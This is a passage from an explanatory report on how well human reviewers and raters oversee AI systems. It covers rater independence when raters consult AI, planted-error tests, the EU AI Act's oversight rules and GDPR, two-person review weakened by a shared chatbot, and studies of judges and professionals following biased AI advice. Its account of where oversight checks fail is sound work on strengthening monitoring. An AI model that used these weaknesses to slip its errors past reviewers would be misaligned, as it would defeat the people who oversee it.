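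Experts make mistakes too. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from theoretical physicists. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong, but when the researchers went back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. In each of these cases, the corrected solution matched the model's answer, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that experts who re-graded leading physics tests found faulty evaluations and near-perfect model performance. A developer who treated the original human answers as final would have marked correct model answers wrong and, in training, might have taught the model the humans' mistakes.

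Rechecking disagreements is therefore worthwhile, but it works well only if the human answers were independent. In the example, suppose an expert who is always right rechecks every item where A and the human label differ. With unaided labels, the recheck misses only 2 shared mistakes, and A's corrected score is 82. With the labels A influenced, it misses 11, and the score is 91. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions. If a tool led one of them to the same wrong answer as Astra, that problem would count as a success, with no disagreement to prompt a recheck.

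### Ways to keep a check on the raters

A developer can have people rate a random subset of items without AI. In the example, 400 unaided ratings would be enough to reveal the 13-point gap between A's two scores, because the margin of error on the lower score would be about 4 points. The subset has to be random, because raters who choose when to work alone will probably choose the easy items. Raters also have to work without AI, which is difficult to enforce when they are at home and can easily open a chatbot. Alternatively, the developer can record every rater's answer before showing any advice, which Shi and colleagues suggest testing. Either method measures the AI's influence, but an expert still has to decide who was right, and should recheck some agreements as well as disagreements.

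Using a helper from a different company is easier but offers less protection. Shi and colleagues found that at least one of Sonnet and Gemini was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% when either model was paired with unaided people. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better than they matched the unaided annotators'. A different model is probably still a better critic than a copy of the one being rated, but its approval should not count as an independent check.

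Showing raters the AI's evidence without its verdict can improve their ratings, but the support for this comes mainly from one fact-checking task, and the benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. The method also depends on the AI finding the right evidence. If the AI misses the one article that contradicts a claim, raters who read only its quotations will miss it too. For some work, such as judging whether an essay is persuasive, there may be no quotation that settles the question.

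Developers can plant errors to test whether raters notice mistakes, as McAleese and colleagues did with bugs. The developer knows the right answer in advance, so the test works even without an expert to settle disputes. But planted bugs differ from the ones models make naturally, and in that study they were more severe and harder for people to find. If the assistant catches the planted errors easily, raters could look vigilant when they are only repeating its warnings. McAleese and colleagues partly avoided this by asking contractors to insert bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. A developer could also report separately how often raters catch planted errors that the assistant has approved. That rate measures what the human adds to the assistant, but only for the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. For other kinds, the developer still needs unaided ratings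 of ordinary output.

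## Can rules that require human review rely on reviewers who consult AI?

Laws that require a person to review automated decisions depend on reviewers much as AI developers depend on raters. For example, a welfare office might be allowed to use software to flag suspected fraud only if an official checks each case before stopping payments. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes such checks as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

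Human review protects people only if the official can reach a view of the case without the software, notices when the software is wrong, and acts on it. Shortfalls at each step compound. If officials can judge for themselves 90% of the cases the software gets wrong, notice the error in half of those, and act on 80% of the errors they notice, they correct only 36% of the software's errors.

A reviewer who can judge a case alone may still miss the AI's error. The separate tie-breakers that Berger and colleagues studied often sided with the AI when it was wrong. Some reviewers suspect an error but go along with the AI anyway, like the radiologists who, fearing legal consequences, would have followed up AI warnings they doubted.

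### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human review of high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide whom to hire or who gets a loan. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard, override or reverse its recommendations. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

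Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that names one. They see a mismatch in who bears the duty to address it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation using the system controls the reviewers' workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how much reviewers defer to the AI. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose competent, trained reviewers and give them authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias.

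Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will think adding a notice is enough to meet the duty. They argue that the Act calls for effective oversight, so a notice that changes nothing shouldn't be enough. But even an effective notice could make reviewers distrust the system in general and reject good advice along with bad. Many of the doctors in earlier experiments already did this, and having full power to override the AI did not by itself make them good at using that power.

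Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The Act's requirements may not apply to an AI that gives second opinions. The Act exempts some tools that examine decisions people have already made, as long as they aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier call this a gap in protection, because people may defer to a tool that its provider intended only as support.

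### Which duties apply now

Article 14 does not apply yet. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect six days before that date and postponed those duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The table combines the Omnibus's dates with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

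| Duty | Start or deadline |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI, and staff training in AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency rules, such as labelling AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems, including the two-person rule | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

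Other high-risk systems already in use when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The new law also weakened the training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### A rule about influence

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. Read literally, Article 22 might not cover an automated decision that a clerk approves without looking at it.

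In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it. This applies even when the lender's staff have real power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation whose trained reviewers know about automation bias could meet its duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

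This test comes closer to requiring an independent judgment, because it concerns how much the score influenced the decision. But influence is hard to prove, because a loan officer who usually agrees with the score may have reached the same decisions from the applicants' payslips. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made the decision.

### Two reviewers and one model

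Both the system under review and any other AI used to check it can make a reviewer's judgment less independent. Suppose a stadium's face-recognition system matches a visitor to a list of banned fans. The reviewer already knows the system's answer, and may see a resemblance because of it. If the reviewer then uploads both photographs to a chatbot, the chatbot's errors can also affect the decision. The chatbot may help if it makes mistakes on different faces than the system does, but it may repeat the system's answer if the reviewer mentions the match. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention reviewers using a second AI in this way.

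A two-person rule should help, because a wrong match has to get past both reviewers. If each reviewer working alone confirms 10% of wrong matches, and their errors are independent, then out of 10,000 wrong matches, each reviewer confirms 1,000 and 100 get past both.

Now suppose both reviewers consult the same model and get the same answer. Each adopts it in a random half of cases and relies on their own judgment in the rest. The results depend on how often the model supports a wrong match.

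| Wrong matches the model supports | Confirmed by a reviewer who consults it | Confirmed by both, if both consult it | Confirmed by both, if only one consults it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 550 | 55 | 55 |
| 5% | 750 | 175 | 75 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 325 | 100 |
| 60% | 3,500 | 1,825 | 350 |

If the model supports 5% of wrong matches, each reviewer becomes more accurate, but 75% more wrong matches get past the pair. If it supports 10%, each reviewer is exactly as accurate as before, but more than three times as many wrong matches get past the pair. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not detect this increase. At that rate, their errors have a correlation of 0.25, which makes the pair equivalent to 1.6 independent reviewers. Letting both consult the model is better than letting neither do so only if it supports fewer than 2.5% of wrong matches, a quarter of a reviewer's own error rate on them.

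The last row, which may look extreme, describes a model that tends to make the same mistakes as the face-recognition system. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. If two systems with that correlation are each wrong on 10% of cases, the second is wrong on 64% of the cases the first gets wrong.

Two reviewers in different rooms who ask the same chatbot could plausibly say that they had verified the match separately. To get two independent views, an organisation would have to keep at least one of them from using the chatbot. In the example, letting only one reviewer use it is better than letting both use it if the chatbot supports more than 1% of wrong matches, and better than letting neither use it if the chatbot supports fewer than 10%.

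### Judges who see risk scores

For years, American courts have given judges risk scores to help them decide whom to release before trial and how to sentence people. Most scores come from simple formulas based on facts such as age and criminal record. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools, reports that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them.

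Those overrides may be sensible. Given one defendant who goes on to reoffend or miss court and one who doesn't, pretrial tools give the first a higher risk score only 64% to 73% of the time. Judges can also consider things the tools leave out, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. But fatigue or a defendant's manner can also affect judges, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when overrides improve decisions. Judges evidently don't approve every score automatically, but we can't tell from the overrides whether they catch the wrong ones.

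A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a single judge a risk score in even-numbered cases and none in odd-numbered ones. Imai and colleagues analysed the preliminary data and found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the design itself may have affected how the judge responded. A judge who sees a score in only half of cases may ignore it to treat all defendants consistently, and might follow it more if it appeared every time.

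In Raji and Liu's models, judges follow the tool less when they see it make mistakes. They also follow it less when it labels many people high-risk, because they can respond to only so many warnings. These results come from mathematical models and simulations based on the Dane County data, so they don't show how large the effects are in court. But they give a reason not to treat an override rate as a fixed trait of the judge. A court could change the rate by lowering the threshold for a warning, even if the judge assesses cases just as well as before.

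### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human review prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

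About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw them from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals followed both kinds of AI equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, German or Italian, and overrode the fair AI in ways that matched this preference.

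In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. Each choice was between two applicants, so people who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time by chance. This may be why EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the experiment, wrote that the professionals "largely ignored" the advice. A regulator who saw only how often they disagreed with the AI might have concluded that they were vigilant reviewers.

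The researchers also warned the professionals with the generic AI that it took account of gender and nationality, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each. The warning was clearly not enough, because they still followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one. The experiment can't show whether the warning had any effect, because everyone who used the generic AI received it.

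One likely reason is that the professionals had something to gain from discriminating. In tests, the generic AI predicted applicants' performance correctly about 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the fair one. Both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate data for testing. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A reviewer with the same priorities might recognise discrimination and allow it anyway.

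### Does human review make bad systems acceptable?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they can do harm. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed software. An agency can answer criticism of a risk score by saying that an official has the last word. If the score leads to an injustice, the agency and the software company can blame the official.

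One of Green's examples is the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS. COMPAS is a commercial tool, and its maker kept its workings secret. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores, partly because judges keep their discretion and receive written warnings about the tool's limits. Green doubts that either protects defendants. London police officers who checked face-recognition matches judged them correct about three times as often as they actually were. When judges in Kentucky used their discretion, they overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

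Other evidence is more favourable. A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software to score the risk to each child, and for a time a fault produced wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had the caller's account of the case to judge by. Green treats this case as a partial exception, but it fits the rest of the evidence well, because reviewers seem most useful when they know something the system doesn't.

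An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that human oversight sometimes works but often fails, so the AI Act should require tests of it. The article reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to the latest research on how people use AI, so that the duties change with the evidence.

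Another possible reply is that human review isn't only about accuracy. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to accept some human error so that people still make the decisions. That is a reason to keep a reviewer who is less accurate than the system, but not one who approves whatever the system recommends, because a person is then no longer making the decision.

Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test than the claim about reviewers' performance. It depends on what agencies would have done without the promise of oversight, and a survey of policies can't show how many would have rejected the software. Some might have used it without a reviewer, and a reviewer who catches a third of its errors is better than none. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that their form of oversight works, rather than simply removing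 reviewers. The public would then review the justification and evidence before an agency could go ahead.

### Which records would show that review works?

Many organisations could easily report how often reviewers override a system, but that rate is a poor measure of how well they judge its decisions. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, 10 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 10. The first corrects 8 errors and reverses 2 right decisions, which leaves 96 right. The second corrects 1 error and reverses 9 right decisions, which leaves 82. Both have an override rate of 10%, and both have exercised the power that Article 14 protects. A low rate is just as hard to interpret, because the system may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking its decisions.

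The most useful addition would be a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the system's output or consulting any other AI. Article 14 doesn't require one. An organisation could then tell whether a loan officer who agrees with the system reached that answer from the payslips or copied the score. It could also count how often reviewers abandon a correct initial answer. The record would have to include which other AI tools the reviewer used and when, or a chatbot's opinion could be recorded as the reviewer's own. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine decision times for signs of inattention. Decision times would reveal a reviewer who approves a file every four seconds, but not one who spends ten minutes reading a chatbot's argument.

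An organisation also needs to know how accurate reviewers are when the system is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide this, because a good system is right on most cases. If a system errs on 5% of cases, 1,000 reviewed cases contain only about 50 errors. If reviewers catch half of them, the estimated catch rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Planting known errors, as some developers do with their raters, would give an answer sooner. The fault in Allegheny amounted to an accidental test of this kind, because researchers could recalculate the scores and see how staff had treated the wrong ones.

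For a two-person rule, the important number is the correlation between the reviewers' errors. An organisation could have pairs of reviewers judge the same sample of cases with and without their usual AI tools. If the correlation rises when they use the tools, the second signature provides less protection than the rule is meant to provide, even if each reviewer has become more accurate.

Some decisions can't be checked against a known correct answer. When a judge detains someone before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have reoffended. In hiring, people may not agree on what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that its provider considers fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If it selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, it fails that test because the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The employer may still think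 the process was fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's threshold. Appeals expose some mistakes, but only those that people know about and can afford to challenge.

Even then, an organisation can measure how much the system influences its reviewers, because that doesn't require knowing who was right. It could hide the output at random and compare decisions made with and without it, as the Dane County trial did. Given Raji and Liu's concerns, it would do better to hide the output from some reviewers for several months than from every reviewer in half of their cases. It could then share the results with the reviewers. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. It also recommends clearer guidance on when to override the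 AI, which the recruiters and bankers had asked for.
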